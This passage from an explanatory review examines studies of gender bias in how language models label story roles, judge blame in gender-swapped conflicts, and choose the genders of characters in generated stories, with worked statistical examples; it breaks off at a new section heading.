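| Role | Genre | Right pairs accepted | Wrong pairs rejected | Number of wrong pairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconformist (protagonist) | Satire | 98.3% | 100% | 2 | 99.2% |
| Ill-fated adventurer (protagonist) | Tragedy | 93.3% | 100% | 1 | 96.7% |
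| Lad in love (protagonist) | Comedy | 85.0% | 100% | 2 | 92.5% |
| Hero (protagonist) | Romance | 78.3% | 100% | 1 | 89.2% |
| Ill-fated partner (companion) | Tragedy | 81.7% | 100% | 3 | 90.8% |
| Witty damsel in love (companion) | Comedy | 70.0% | 91.7% | 2 | 80.8% |
| Faithful victim (companion) | Romance | 56.7% | 72.2% | 3 | 64.4% |
| Rebellion partner (companion) | Satire | 46.7% | 58.3% | 2 | 52.5% |

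The mentors and antagonists fell in between, from 75.3% to 91.7%.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each role had one to three wrong pairs. The perfect rejection rate for "hero" comes from six models all rejecting one wrong pair, the Fairy Godmother as the hero of *Cinderella*.

"Rebellion partner" had two wrong pairs, and the models' only errors on them concerned Helmholtz Watson in *Brave New World*. The answer key lists Bernard Marx as John the Savage's partner in rebellion, but five of the six models accepted Helmholtz instead. Some argued that Helmholtz joins John in open revolt while Bernard acts out of self-interest and cowardice, which is a reasonable reading of the novel. Without this case, the role's balanced accuracy would be about 73% instead of 52.5%.

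Many of the correct pairs that models rejected were also debatable. The answer key lists Mrs Fairfax, the housekeeper, as the "donor" who helps the heroine of *Jane Eyre*, but several models chose the uncle who leaves Jane his money or the teacher who encourages her. For *Fahrenheit 451*, models rejected Clarisse as Montag's partner in rebellion on the grounds that she inspires it but disappears too early. Soares de Lima and colleagues suggest that protagonists are easier for models because the plot depends on them, whereas a companion's contribution is often emotional or thematic, and several characters may share it.

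### Whether the models do worse on women

The researchers did not report accuracy by the characters' gender, and neither did the earlier trope studies. Accuracy by role is not a reliable substitute. Women fill only 6 of the 40 protagonist roles in the key and at least 30 of the 40 companion roles, but the scores do not consistently follow this gender split. Eight of the ten ill-fated partners are women, and that role scored 90.8%. Half of the rebellion partners, the lowest-scoring role, are men, including Peeta in *The Hunger Games* and Orr in *Catch-22*.

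Comedy comes closest to a direct comparison of men and women, because all ten lads in love are men and all ten witty damsels are women. The models accepted 85% of the lads, 70% of the damsels, and 85% of the "troubleshooters", the comic mentors, who are also all men. These gaps could reflect gender, but they could just as easily reflect the role names, since a damsel has to be witty as well as in love. The pairings can also be odd. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, the key has Claudio as the lad and Beatrice as the damsel, although Claudio is in love with Hero.

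Separating these explanations would require comparing women and men in the same roles, with enough right and wrong pairs for each. This dataset has too few such pairs. Among the protagonists, for example, any figure for women would be based on six characters.

### The problem with the answer key

Soares de Lima and colleagues made their answer key with another language model, GPT-5.2. They gave it a genre and the four role names, and asked for a work whose characters clearly fit the roles. They then reviewed each proposal and tried again if it was ambiguous or wrong. They describe the result as a consistent set of interpretations, not a definitive truth. This is a reasonable way to find works that suit a theory, but it favours stories whose characters fill the roles in expected ways. The theory also derives from Jung's male-centred scheme, as the researchers acknowledge.

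The results are most striking in romance. In the 1950 film *Cinderella*, the hero is Prince Charming and Cinderella is the "faithful victim". This doesn't fit the scheme's logic. The donor is supposed to help the hero, but the Fairy Godmother, who is the donor in the key, helps Cinderella. In *Pretty Woman* and *Sabrina*, the heroes are also the men, and Vivian and Sabrina are their faithful victims. In *Notting Hill*, the bookseller William Thacker is both the hero and the faithful victim, and Anna Scott, the film star he falls in love with, is the villain.

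A model that rejected Prince Charming because the story follows Cinderella would lose a mark, while one that assumed the man must be the hero would gain one. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 films each have a woman and a man who could be the lead. A careful reader would choose the man in 60 films and the woman in 40. The answer key lists the man in 85, because it wrongly lists him in 25 of the woman's films. A model that always chooses the man would then agree with the key 85% of the time, while the careful reader would agree only 75% of the time.

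Separate scores for women and men would expose the crude model in this example. It would be right about all 85 of the key's male leads and none of its 15 female leads, for an average of 50%. The careful reader would match the key on 60 of the 85 men and all 15 women, for an average of about 85%. The balanced accuracy that Soares de Lima and colleagues use would not expose the crude model, because it balances right pairs against wrong pairs and ignores gender. But separate scores would not expose a subtler model that made exactly the same 25 mistakes as the key, because it would score 100% for both genders. Only a better key, or a test that does not need one, would reveal those mistakes.

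Agreement between models does not show that their labels are correct either. Any two of the six models gave the same answer 82% of the time on average, compared with the 55% the researchers expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60, which the researchers call substantial. They also left GPT-5.2 out of the six so that it would not be evaluating its own work. But all these models learned from overlapping collections of text about famous stories. If that text usually treats the prince as the hero, this shared bias can make the models agree with one another and with the answer key.

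Answer keys from TV Tropes have a similar weakness, although people wrote them. If contributors are quicker to notice a hot scientist when the scientist is a woman, a model with the same habit will match their labels more often than one without it. TiMoS and the 72-trope data both depend on these contributors.

### Working without a fixed key

Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026) still regard automatic trope detection as difficult, so in *Narrative Structure in Tropes* they start with the tropes that the wiki's contributors list for each episode of the sitcom *Friends* and use a model only to find the lines of dialogue where each trope occurs. In a check of 50 tropes per model, a GPT-4-class model found suitable lines 90% of the time, Gemini 70% and LLaMA 64%. This task is easier than labelling, because the model is given the trope and an explanation of it. Zhang and colleagues also treat the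 contributors' labels as correct, so any bias in those labels carries over into their analysis.

Another approach lets the model choose its own words. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) presents a software package that splits a script or novel into short pieces and has a model list what each character does, says and thinks in each piece. The model then attaches traits to each behaviour, such as "reckless" or "protective". Next, the package looks for different names for the same character, and finally a person checks a random sample of the labels against the text.

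In a demonstration on *The Simpsons Movie*, the researcher judged 95 of 100 sampled labels correct, four questionable and one incorrect. Homer's most frequent traits were "humorous" (seven mentions) and "impulsive" (seven), while Marge's were "concerned" (nine) and "protective" (five). "Concerned" was also one of the two most frequent traits for their daughter Lisa.

The overall portrait could be skewed even if every one of these labels were right. If the model noted Marge's worrying every time but often missed her resourcefulness, checking the labels it produced would not reveal the problem. Rosenbusch warns that the 95% figure does not cover omissions, and a second demonstration suggests how many there can be. The package produced 1,981 labelled behaviours from *Pride and Prejudice* when the novel was split into 343 short pieces, but only 578 when it was split into 61 chapters. The labels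 in the two samples were about equally accurate. To find out whether a model leaves out different things for women and men, researchers would have to list the characters' behaviour independently and compare that list with the model's.

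## When a character's gender changes the label

Researchers can use a gender-swap test to check whether a character's gender affects a model's labels, even without knowing which labels are correct. They have the model label a text, change a character's gender, and have the model label the new version. Most of the work is making sure that the two versions differ only in gender. If they do, a consistent change in the labels must come from gender.

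### How to swap a character's gender

For the sketch of Dr Ruth Hallam, the kidnapped earthquake scientist, the test has five steps:

1. Choose a text whose plot would work with a woman or a man, and labels that fit either, such as "absent-minded professor", "rescued captive" and "hero".
2. Change the name, pronouns, titles and kinship words. Ruth becomes Martin, "she" becomes "he", and the four uses of "her" become "him" twice and "his" twice. That is six words out of 54.
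3. Read the two versions side by side, checking that every gendered word has changed and that no other word has.
4. Have the model label each version on its own, several times, because its answer may vary even when the text stays the same.
5. Repeat this with many texts, then count how many labels changed and in which direction.

Swapping the gendered words in a text is harder than it looks. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, tried to do this for whole novels and found that chatbots made too many mistakes. In July 2026, ChatGPT swapped the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and correctly changed the narrator's dog from male to female, but it left the Finnish woman who cooks his breakfast as a woman. Draelos attributes this to gender bias in the model, though one sentence is not enough to prove it. Whatever the cause, such an error would spoil a swap test because it removes the kind of unusual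 combination of gender and role that the test needs.

Draelos's own program works from a fixed list of more than 930 replacements and uses a language model only to choose between "him" and "his", or between "her" and "hers". About 15 sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* and 38 in *Gatsby* still needed editing by hand. In one, the narrator wipes dried shaving lather from a man's cheek. The man becomes a woman in the swapped version, so Draelos moved the lather to her ankle. Draelos left pregnancy in because it has no male equivalent, so David Buchanan (formerly Daisy) has a baby.

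Adapting a character's description to a new gender helps a reader enjoy a gender-swapped novel, but it complicates a labelling test. If "perfume" becomes "cologne" and "beautiful" becomes "handsome", the description has changed along with the gender. If the original words stay, the text may read oddly, and the model might react to the oddness. Running the test both ways would show whether adapting the wording affects the labels.

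Names pose a similar problem. Draelos first kept the original names, found the story hard to follow, and switched to similar-sounding names that suited the period, such as Kit for Kitty. *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (Chance, Yin and colleagues, 2025) kept the original names in its fairy tales, partly because the tales come from many cultures and a model may misidentify which names are female. But a male Cinderella is still recognisable as Cinderella, and a model may have memorised how people usually describe her. Using obscure or newly written texts avoids this problem.

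Researchers must also decide whether to change the gender of the people around the character. In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) tried changing the gender of only one of two people on a first date. The models then tended to base their explanations on the couple's apparent homosexuality, so the researchers swapped the other person's gender as well. This kept the couple heterosexual but changed two characters instead of one.

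Freely rewriting a story for a different gender can change more than the character's gender, so it can't replace a controlled swap. In *When the Hero Becomes a Girl*, Chen and Yan (2025) found that fan fiction writers used stereotyped words to mark characters whose gender they had changed. GPT-3.5 did something similar when Chance and colleagues had it rewrite fairy tales. In one tale, the man fights in a war, but the woman who replaces him avoids going. A model that labelled these two versions differently might be labelling both correctly, because the characters act differently.

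### Why one plot can get two labels

Bayes' rule shows how a label can flip even when the swap is perfect. Imagine a model choosing between "damsel" and "hero" for a character whose story fits both equally well. "Damsel" here means any captive who waits for rescue, of either gender. In the examples that the model learned from, damsels and heroes are equally common, 90% of the damsels are women, and 30% of the heroes are women. (These figures are invented.) The chance of "damsel" is then:

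P(damsel | woman) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

P(damsel | man) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%

If a male and a female character do exactly the same things, a model that picks the more likely label will call the woman a damsel and the man a hero.

Plots rarely fit both labels equally well. If a plot fits "damsel" R times as well as it fits "hero", the odds of "damsel" are 3R to 1 for a woman and R/7 to 1 for a man. Changing the character's gender therefore changes the label only when R is between one third and seven. A plot in which the character overpowers the guards and walks out might have an R of one tenth, and one in which the character does nothing but wait might have an R of ten, so the first character is labeled a hero and the second a damsel regardless of gender.

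Flips should therefore cluster in ambiguous texts, so the share of labels that flip depends on the choice of texts as well as on the model. A model with strong gender associations could produce no flips on clear-cut plots and many on borderline ones.

### Heroes, heroines and emotional plots

*Unveiling gender bias in LLM-generated hero and heroine narratives* (Van Blerck et al., 2025) applied the gender swap to whole story structures. Six language models wrote stories that followed either the Hero's Journey or the Heroine's Journey, templates associated with Campbell and Murdock. The protagonist's gender was already linked to the type of journey in these stories. The researchers then changed the protagonist's gender, kept the rest of the story, and had the same models identify which journey it followed.

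The models had difficulty separating the protagonist's gender from the story's structure. They frequently assigned men in emotionally driven stories to the Heroine's Journey and women in stories about logic-driven conflicts to the Hero's Journey. Van Blerck and colleagues conclude that the models often use gender as a shortcut.

These particular errors, however, are not the ones that a simple gender shortcut would produce. For the labels to be wrong, the men's stories must have been Hero's Journeys and the women's must have been Heroine's Journeys. A model that matched men with the Hero's Journey and women with the Heroine's Journey would have got both right. A model that went by emotional tone would have got both wrong:

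| Correct journey | Plot | Protagonist | Label by gender alone | Label by tone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero's | Emotional | Man | Hero's (right) | Heroine's (wrong) |
| Hero's | Emotional | Woman | Heroine's (wrong) | Heroine's (wrong) |
| Heroine's | Logic-driven | Woman | Heroine's (right) | Hero's (wrong) |
| Heroine's | Logic-driven | Man | Hero's (wrong) | Hero's (wrong) |

The errors that van Blerck and colleagues describe are typical of a model that relies on tone. This could still involve a stereotype, because treating emotion as a sign of a heroine's story associates emotion with women. But this bias differs from reacting to the word "he" or "she", and changing the pronouns would not reveal it.

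Gender and tone could also work together. A model might give more weight to a man's grief than to a woman's because it is less expected, and so be more likely to label his story a Heroine's Journey. Comparing the two versions of each emotional Hero's Journey would test this. If, for instance, the models mislabelled 40% of them whether the lead was a man or a woman, tone would be enough to explain the errors. If they mislabelled 40% with a man and 20% with a woman, the protagonist's gender would matter too, though in the opposite direction from the simple shortcut.

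Some of the errors may also come from the stories themselves. Each story's correct label is the journey a model was told to write, and the model may not have followed that instruction well. A story meant as a Hero's Journey that spends most of its length on grief and reconciliation could be closer to Murdock's scheme, and "Heroine's Journey" would then be a fair label.

### Questions about fairy tales

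Chance and colleagues studied reading comprehension instead of labels. They used a set of 10,580 questions on 278 fairy tales, designed for children from kindergarten to eighth grade. They trained two small models, T5 and BART, on the original tales and then tested them on versions with the genders swapped in the story, the question and the answer. A model that relies on stereotypes should do worse on the swapped versions, such as one where a princess rescues a prince.

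The researchers swapped the words in three ways: with a fixed list of word pairs, by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the text, and with a list that GPT-3.5 built up as the program met new nouns. T5's scores, which measure how closely the wording of its answers matches the correct ones, fell slightly with all three:

| Questions about | Original tales | Fixed word list | GPT-3.5 rewrite | List built by GPT-3.5 |
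|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.3 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Setting | 89.6 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| Characters | 85.7 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Feelings | 49.4 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 43.8 |

Damage to the text is a likely reason for the drop, which Chance and colleagues take as a sign of learned bias. Scores for setting fell as well, even though where a tale takes place has little to do with anyone's gender. With the list built by GPT-3.5, for example, the software split "didn't" in two, treated "didn" as a gendered word and replaced it with "dida". One of the researchers rated 50 samples of the swapped text, giving this method 4.5 out of 5 for grammar and the full rewrite 5. But the full rewrite had faults such as failing to change "father" to "mother", and it scored only 4.08 for the quality of its swaps.

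The fixed list gives the most control over what changes, and T5's overall score fell by less than one point with it. BART's results were mixed, and it sometimes did better on the swapped tales. Any effect of stereotypes on these answers was therefore small, and the experiment cannot cleanly separate it from the effect of clumsy rewriting.

### Who gets the blame

The largest swap experiments test moral judgement, which is relevant to story roles because deciding who is at fault is similar to deciding who is the villain and who is the victim. The results mostly favour women.

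Bajaj and colleagues gave ten models 908 pairs of very short stories, identical except for gender, and asked whether the main character's behaviour was moral, immoral, both or impossible to judge. When the models had to explain their reasoning, their answers differed within 6% of pairs for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and within 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 63% and 88% of these differences favoured the female character, depending on the model.

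These rates do not apply to ordinary stories. From more than 165,000 scenarios, the researchers selected those where an early GPT-3.5 model's verdict changed with gender or was uncertain. This is a sensible way to look for hidden bias, but it selects borderline cases, where Bayes' rule predicts the most flips. The rates also depend on the prompt. The same GPT-3.5 model changed its verdict in 46% of pairs when it gave only an answer and in 18% when it also gave its reasoning. For Llama 3 70B, giving reasoning raised the rate from 8% to 12%.

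Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024) found in *SOCIALGAZE* that models were disproportionately harsh on male narrators in about 1,500 conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-3.5 blamed the narrator 51% of the time, compared with 16% for the forum's users. Prompting the model to summarise the conflict and consider both sides reduced its rate to 24%, but similar gender differences remained.

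*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test using 11,270 conflicts from the same forum, each between a narrator and one other person. GPT-4o rewrote each conflict in four versions, one for every combination of female or male narrator and opponent. Four models then judged whether the narrator was to blame. None of the four was among the strongest models available when the paper appeared.

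Depending on the model, changing one person's gender altered 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured the woman. Making the narrator a woman reduced the narrator's odds of blame by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying the narrator's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2.

In one conflict, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models cleared a male narrator with a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. This swap also turns a gay couple into a straight one, which is a weakness in the design, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 6,855 conflicts that were clearly not romantic. The other person's gender still had an effect in every model, but a smaller one, multiplying the odds by roughly 2.1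 to 4.2. The effect of the narrator's gender remained clear in three of the four models.

Some of the verdicts would have changed without a swap. The researchers also ran 150 of the conflicts five times per version, and GPT-5 mini's answers matched its own majority verdict 90% to 93% of the time. Two runs disagree with each other more often than a single run disagrees with the majority. For example, if a model clears the narrator in four runs out of five, it matches its majority 80% of the time, but two of those runs picked at random disagree 40% of the time. By the same reasoning, two runs of GPT-5 mini on an identical text would disagree in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. In the main test, its verdict changed in 10.7% of the swapped pairs, so chance alone could account for that many changes if the settings were the same.

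Chance cannot explain the direction of these changes, because random changes should favour women and men equally often. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict in the woman's favour 3,502 times and in the man's favour 1,326 times. The difference is 4.8% of all its comparisons, which is a better measure of gender's effect than the 10.7% in which the verdict changed. Across the four models, this net effect ranges from 1.7% to 5.2%.

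Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the narrator's opponent on scales from 1 to 10. When the opponent was a woman, the ratings for vulnerability and harm suffered rose by about 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the rating for responsibility fell by a similar amount. Her rating for agency, meaning control over the situation, fell by about 0.2. A model can therefore favour a woman while rating her as less able to act, which matches the traditional stereotype.

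If fiction works the same way, a swap test should track the labels of every character, not just the one whose gender changes. If Ruth Hallam becomes Martin, a model might label the scientist a captive in both versions but describe the executive who ordered the kidnapping as slightly less villainous in the second.

### Gender without pronouns

A partial remedy is to remove the names and pronouns, so that Hallam becomes "the scientist" throughout. The model would then have no explicit gender to react to, but the rest of the text can still indicate gender.

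In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021), Huang, Brahman and colleagues examined stories by GPT-2, an early language model. They used software to infer the protagonist's traits, motives and mental states, then trained a classifier to predict the protagonist's gender from these inferences alone. It was right 68% of the time, so GPT-2 must have written somewhat different stories for women and men.

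Physical descriptions that look neutral can also suggest a gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 phrases like "short hair" or "a defined jawline" from novels, people and language models. They asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to use each phrase for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender, so nobody compared genders directly. Participants associated 53% of the phrases significantly more with one gender than with the others. Because they were judging what someone would say, their answers reflect associations they are familiar with but may not endorse.

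Sixteen language models answered the same question. Their ratings partly followed the human ones but were less spread out, and they matched people's associations with women better than those with men. A model could therefore still associate a character with a gender when the description has no pronouns, though not always the gender a human reader would expect.

Among the phrases that people supplied, those that suited women tended not to suit men (a correlation of −0.61). Among the phrases from novels, the correlation was weakly positive (0.27), probably because novelists use many unusual descriptions that readers think improbable for anyone. Descriptions in fiction may therefore be less tied to gender than the stock phrases people think of first, but six novels are too few to be sure.

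This limits what a swap test can detect. If Ruth Hallam's sketch mentioned her defined waist, Martin would have one too after the swap, and the model would read a male name alongside a description it might associate with women. The test measures only the effect of the words that changed, so a model that relies mainly on the descriptions could give both versions the same label and appear unbiased.

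In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had language models write 2,000 short stories with gender-neutral names and no hints about a character's background. These stories gave them a baseline for measuring how demographic details affect labels. The task was to rate each character's intellect, appearance and power as low, neutral or high based on the character's behaviour.

The most accurate method was to have a model read the whole story and rate the character directly, but these ratings were more sensitive to the character's demographics than those from a less accurate two-step method. In the two-step method, one model listed words describing the character sentence by sentence, and another rated the character from that list. The second model never saw the story, which probably removed some demographic cues along with useful context. Both methods were more accurate and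 fairer than an older technique that didn't use a large language model, so accuracy and fairness do not always conflict.

### When gender is legitimate evidence

One could object that a model should use gender because it makes the labels more accurate. In the damsel and hero example, a model that ignored gender would have to guess and would be correct 50% of the time. Using gender raises this to 80%, because 90 of every 100 damsels are women and 70 of every 100 heroes are men.

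Some role names include gender in their meaning, such as "damsel in distress" and the "lad in love" that Soares de Lima and colleagues use for the protagonist of a comedy. A fair test of these roles would have to label characters by their underlying function, such as protagonist or companion.

Gender can also matter to the plot. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the Bennet daughters need to marry partly because the family estate will pass to a male relative. If just one daughter were a son, he could inherit it, and much of the story would make no sense. Draelos swaps the gender of every character, so property passes down the female line and the five Bennet sons need wives. A model that labels Elizabeth differently when only her gender is swapped may have understood the inheritance rules.

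None of this justifies using gender to choose labels that depend only on what happens in the story. A rescued captive, for example, is someone whom others set free. If the text shows who freed the character, gender adds no relevant information, and a model that still changes its label when the gender changes has either missed the event or given it too little weight. If the text doesn't show who freed the character, the accurate answer is that the role is unclear.

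The 80% figure also doesn't show whether the errors fall on men or women, just as the overall score didn't for the model that always chose the male lead. With evenly balanced plots, the model would get all 70 men right and all 30 women wrong among every 100 heroes. A scholar who used these labels to study how often women are heroes would find no female heroes.

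## How many women and men models write into stories

Two recent audits of how many women and men appear in generated stories seem to contradict each other. Models wrote mostly about women when asked for stories about people with particular jobs, but included almost no female characters when finishing stories about talking animals. The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both audits included OpenAI's GPT-4o.

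### ChatGPT's female doctors

Early language models tended to associate jobs with men. GPT-2, for example, linked more occupations to male pronouns than to female ones, according to research cited in *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025). By early 2024 this had changed, at least for some jobs. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner had GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, write about a day in the life of somebody in each of 66 professions, without specifying the person's gender. Half the professions were stereotypically female and half stereotypically male, according to ratings from an older psychology experiment, so a model would have written about roughly equal numbers of women and men whether it followed the stereotypes or ignored them. GPT-3.5 wrote about women in 1,171 of 1,782 stories, or 66%.

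The extra women were concentrated in certain jobs. Doctors were women in 97% of their stories, and lawyers, dentists, astronauts and research scientists in at least 80%. Pilots, professors, chefs and executives were split fairly evenly between women and men. Carpenters, butchers and computer programmers remained male, more so than the human ratings would suggest. There was no similar shift toward men in the stereotypically female professions. In all but five of them, every main character was a woman.

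Spillner noticed that most of the jobs that had switched were prestigious, and suggests two hypotheses, neither of which the experiment could test. The people whose feedback helped train ChatGPT may have known about the stereotype of the male doctor and corrected it, but not thought about the one for butchers. Or short stories published online may already have this pattern.

### Ten models and 106 occupations

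Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, applied the same idea on a larger scale. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Google's Gemini, for the opening and setting of a story about a person with a given occupation, "including the full name of the main character". Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 in total. Software then inferred each character's gender from the name, and its results matched the researchers' hand labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked.

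Women made up between about 65% and more than 80% of the characters, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only 5. In each model, however, at least half of the 106 occupations must have been more than 80% women, because the median occupation had fewer than 20% men. The 35 are presumably the occupations that reached 80% in all ten models, so that figure probably understates how strongly any single model leans toward women.

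The order of the occupations was much more conventional. Chen and colleagues ranked them from most female to most male and compared this ranking with two others, one from the human stereotype ratings and one from US labour statistics. Their measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every possible pair of occupations:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that come in opposite orders. The ten models average 0.65 against the stereotypes and 0.56 against the labour statistics. If there are no ties, about 82% and 78% of pairs, respectively, are in the same order. All ten models are closer to the stereotypes, but the average difference is only about four pairs in a hundred. Part of it may arise because the labour statistics are coarser, with a single category for "writers and authors", for example, whereas the ratings treat "writer"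 and "author" separately.

A model can therefore write mostly about women and still rank jobs stereotypically by their share of men. If men are 0% of its nurses, 20% of its lawyers and 80% of its carpenters, women are the majority overall, but the jobs are in the order most people would expect.

Mickel and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies and character sketches for 63 occupations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 all produced more women than men on average, and the two newer models produced more women than GPT-3.5 did. Plumbers, janitors and carpenters were again exceptions, as their share of women changed little. The researchers warn that more women does not mean models describe women and men in the same way.

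### An average in which errors cancel

To summarise each model in one number, Chen and colleagues calculated its averaged male proportion deviation:

AMPD = (1/N) × Σ (Pᵢ − Bᵢ)

Here N is the number of occupations, Pᵢ is the proportion of men the model wrote for occupation i, and Bᵢ is the proportion in the benchmark, which is either the labour statistics or the stereotype ratings. A negative result means the model wrote a lower proportion of men than the benchmark.

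The sign of each deviation matters, so an excess of men in one job can offset a shortage in another. Three occupations with invented figures are enough for this to happen:

| Occupation | Men in the benchmark | Men in the model's stories | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 15% | 0% | −0.15 |
| Lawyer | 55% | 40% | −0.15 |
| Bartender | 40% | 70% | +0.30 |

The average error is (−0.15 − 0.15 + 0.30) / 3 = 0, which is a perfect score even though the model is wrong about every job. Ignoring the minus signs gives the mean absolute error, which is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the mean absolute error.

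Chen and colleagues' main result holds despite cancellation. Their ten models score between −0.14 and −0.29 against the labour statistics. Since cancellation can only bring an average closer to zero, the average size of the error must be at least 14 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. However, Chen and colleagues also describe the deviation as consistently negative "across all 106 occupations", which the score can't establish, because the average could be negative even if the models wrote too many men into some occupations.

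The scores against the stereotype ratings are lower still, from −0.19 to −0.35, but harder to interpret. Raters judged how likely a word such as "lawyer" was to refer to a man on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers converted a rating of 4 to 50%, 7 to 100% and so on, but someone who gives "lawyer" a 5 does not necessarily believe that two thirds of lawyers are men.

### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models one line of a story, in which an animal says it must go somewhere. Each model continued the story from the animal's arrival in up to three sentences. The researchers used seven animals, four destinations, and two or three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. They ran each combination 50 times, collected 23,800 stories, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

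The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories and female in 2.2%. The model used a neutral pronoun in another 38.2%, and in the remaining 19% it used no pronoun and repeated "the bear" or "the pig". Together, these two neutral groups make up 57.2% of the stories, although "he" is more common than either alone. The neutral pronoun was nearly always "it", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

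The models differed widely. The last column of this table leaves out the neutral stories and gives the female share of the rest:

| Model | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
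| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human volunteers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

More than half of the 513 female animals were cats. Each animal had 3,400 stories, in which 19 dogs and 8 bears were female. The destination made less difference than the animal, and not in the way a stereotype would predict. Females made up 1.8% of the animals that went to the kitchen and 2.8% of those that went to the river.

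The human figures come from 1,327 readers of the data journalism site The Pudding, who completed nearly the same line. Finkley and colleagues conclude that models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but this compares the models' stories about all four destinations with human stories about the river only. On the river stories alone, the human figure of 13.4% is nearly five times the models' 2.8%, which is still a large gap. The readers were also self-selected and may not be typical of the public.

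The paper's title refers to its argument that neutral wording, which looks like a way to avoid bias, erases female characters. The numbers only partly support this. In the river stories, the models gave 34.4% of the animals a gender. If a quarter of those had been female, as in the volunteers' stories, 8.7% of all the stories would have had a female animal. Neutral wording would then explain the fall from 13.4% to 8.7%. The further fall to 2.8% would come from models choosing "he" far more often than people do when they give an animal a gender.

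This calculation assumes that "it" replaces "he" and "she" in proportion. If models use "it" mostly where a person would have written "she", neutral wording accounts for more of the loss. The results for cats suggest that this may happen. Volunteers made cats female more often than any other animal, and 88.6% of the models' river cats were neutral, compared with 52.7% of the volunteers'. But OLMo 3, the most neutral model, had the second-highest share of female animals, so more neutral wording does not always mean fewer females.

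### What could reconcile the two results

GPT-4o appears in both audits and in a third, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*. Its results depend heavily on the request:

| Study | Request | What the researchers counted | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The opening of a story about a named person with a given job | Gender of the main character's name | Fewer than 20% men in the median occupation |
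| Masoudian and colleagues | A simple story that a child can understand | All gendered words and names | About 28% female |
| Finkley and colleagues | The next lines of a story about an animal | Pronouns for the animal | 2.8% female, 40.2% male |

The 28% figure comes from a "gender gap", the male share of the gendered words minus the female share. GPT-4o's average gap was 0.432. The two shares add up to 1, so they averaged 71.6% male and 28.4% female. GPT-4o mini, which also leans towards women in Chen and colleagues' stories, had a larger gap in favour of men, at 0.468.

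The difference may come from naming a job in the request. A request for a story about a doctor may lead a model to draw on the many discussions about women in medicine, while a request for any simple story would not. Masoudian and colleagues' results fit this idea. So does an informal check by Spillner, who asked for children's stories about the same professions and saw much the same bias, which suggests that writing for children is not enough to raise the share of male characters. But none of these studies gave the same model both kinds of request and measured the results in the same way. Masoudian and colleagues counted words for every character, so a story about a girl with a father and two brothers could count as mostly male.

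Another possibility is that models treat animals differently from people, as human writers do. Finkley and colleagues cite research on twentieth-century children's books in which the share of female human characters rose steadily but the share of female animals did not. English also allows "it" for an animal but hardly ever for a person, so a writer can easily leave a bear's gender open. Chen and colleagues ruled this out by requiring a full name. Even without that requirement, GPT-3.5 left the gender open in only two of Spillner's 1,782 stories. Finkley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the models on human characters, so the effect of species remains untested.

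The wording of a request can change the gender a model chooses. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six models prompts about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompts included an instruction or mentioned gender, the models became more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned what bias tests usually look like and what answers people expect. But their prompts were single sentences, and neither of the two story audits mentioned gender, so this experiment does not explain why those audits differ.

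A direct test would vary the species and the job separately. The same model would write about an earthquake scientist, a bear who is an earthquake scientist, a person who goes to the river and a bear who goes to the river, and all four would be counted the same way. If the bear scientist were usually "she", the job would be the cause, but if it were usually "he" or "it", the species would matter more.

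### Whether training adds women

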